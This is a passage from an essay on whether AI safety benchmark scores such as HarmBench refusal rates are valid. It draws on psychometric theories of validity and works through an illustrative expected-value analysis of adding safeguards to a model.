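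"Valid" could mean "justified" here, in which case a valid score may still turn out to be wrong. That is a reasonable use of the word, but an official who reads that a score is valid will probably assume it is accurate and, if it is wrong, could find out through an attack.

### Asking whether the property exists

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other things are not part of this definition, so the absence of catastrophes does not prevent a safety score from being valid. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the property produces the scores.

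Researchers could test the refusal score by strengthening or weakening the processes inside a model that lead it to refuse dangerous requests, then checking whether the score rises or falls accordingly. The score would be invalid if models scored differently only because some had been trained on the prompts.

The claim about catastrophe is harder to defend under this definition. The risk of an attack isn't a property of the tested model alone, because it also depends on attackers, suppliers, police and other available models. The causation is also in the wrong direction, since unwillingness to help might lower the risk of an attack, but a lower risk doesn't make a model refuse more often. A refusal test could therefore be valid for unwillingness to help, but hardly for catastrophic risk.

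Officials need to know more than whether a test meets this definition. They could have a test that perfectly measures unwillingness to help and still not know how many attacks that unwillingness prevents. Read literally, the definition is also very permissive, because a test would meet it even if the property caused only a small part of the differences in scores.

### How AI researchers use these theories

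*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* uses Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity and tests its first condition, that the property must exist. After finding that a single refusal trait could not account for the HarmBench results, it did not test causation. Models' estimated tendencies to refuse direct requests and requests set in a longer scenario correlated at 0.79, but their correlations with the tendency to refuse copyright requests were only 0.45 and 0.60.

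These results don't rule out that refusal affects HarmBench scores, so HarmBench could still be a valid test of refusal on a literal reading of the definition. Its 56 items on chemical and biological harm are the study's closest thing to a catastrophic-risk test, but the audit did not compare them with any outcome.

Salaudeen and colleagues prefer to keep the kinds of validity separate, and they ask for more evidence when the gap between what a test measures and what people claim it shows is wider. A model's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can do textbook algebra but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The European Union's AI Act names benchmarks as one indicator for classifying models by systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks don't capture that risk, the classification may be meaningless and create a false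 sense of security.

Freiesleben and Zezulka choose the argument-based view over the definition by Borsboom and colleagues because they want to know what people may infer from a score rather than what exists. One of their cases is WeatherBench, which compares weather forecasting models. They argue that policymakers can rely on it to choose a model only if its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that follow. None of these three works declares a catastrophic-risk score valid, though none is mainly about such scores.

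### Measuring, predicting and justifying action

The four positions conflict partly because they address different claims: that a score measures a capability or tendency, that it predicts catastrophe, or that it is good enough to act on. Anastasi's standard is about prediction, while the definition by Borsboom and colleagues is only about measurement. Messick and Kane also ask whether the evidence supports a particular use.

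A score can measure a tendency accurately without predicting catastrophe, for example if every serious attacker uses some other model. A score could also predict fewer attacks without measuring a model's unwillingness to help. Suppose newer models get high refusal scores only because they recognize the test prompts, while their developers also check customers' identities more strictly. High scores would then go with fewer attacks because of the stricter checks.

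Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), argues that establishing what a score means and deciding whether to use it require different kinds of evidence. A biology exam may measure pupils' knowledge well, but that doesn't settle whether schools should deny diplomas to those who fail. Evidence that the exam keeps pupils in school also wouldn't show that it measures biology. He says nobody has ever produced the single combined judgment that Messick's definition of validity requires.

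Using a test occasionally reveals something about what its scores mean. Cizek describes an experiment in which men packed golf balls more slowly than women because they had to sit so close to the assembly line that their longer arms got in the way. The men's higher failure rate showed that the test of "packing speed" partly measured arm length.

Cizek also holds that any use of a test requires strong evidence about what its scores mean. This rule is sensible for diplomas, where a misleading score harms the person who took the test, but it is too strict for precautions against a catastrophe.

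### Acting on an unproven score

Suppose a second model refuses only 60 percent of the weapons prompts, and its developer could add a safeguard for $20 million a year. If the poor score reflects a real danger, the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, and the safeguard would remove 80 percent of that added risk. If the score is misleading, the model adds no risk and the safeguard achieves nothing. All these figures are invented. The expected yearly saving is

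P(real danger) × 0.001 × 0.8 × $100 billion = P(real danger) × $80 million

Reviewers read the evidence and put the probability of real danger at 40 percent. The expected saving is then $32 million, so the safeguard is worth its cost, even though the reviewers think the score is probably misleading. At 20 percent, the expected saving falls to $16 million and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost. As with the outbreak safeguards, the reviewers only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, which is 25 percent.

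The score must still measure something relevant to justify the decision. For the model that refuses 97 percent of the prompts, the reviewers might put the probability of danger at 10 percent, which makes the expected saving $8 million and the safeguard a poor investment. If they thought the test measured nothing relevant, they would have no reason to treat the two models differently, though they might still recommend safeguards for both on other grounds.

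With a break-even point of 25 percent, acting on a bad score also takes less evidence than acting on a good one. A bad score justifies adding the safeguard if it leaves more than a 25 percent chance that the model is dangerous, while a good score justifies omitting the safeguard only if reviewers are at least 75 percent sure that the model is not dangerous. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, the break-even point falls to 2.5 percent, and reviewers would have to be 97.5 percent sure. A developer that cites a "low" or "very low" risk rating to justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that cites a bad score to justify adding them.
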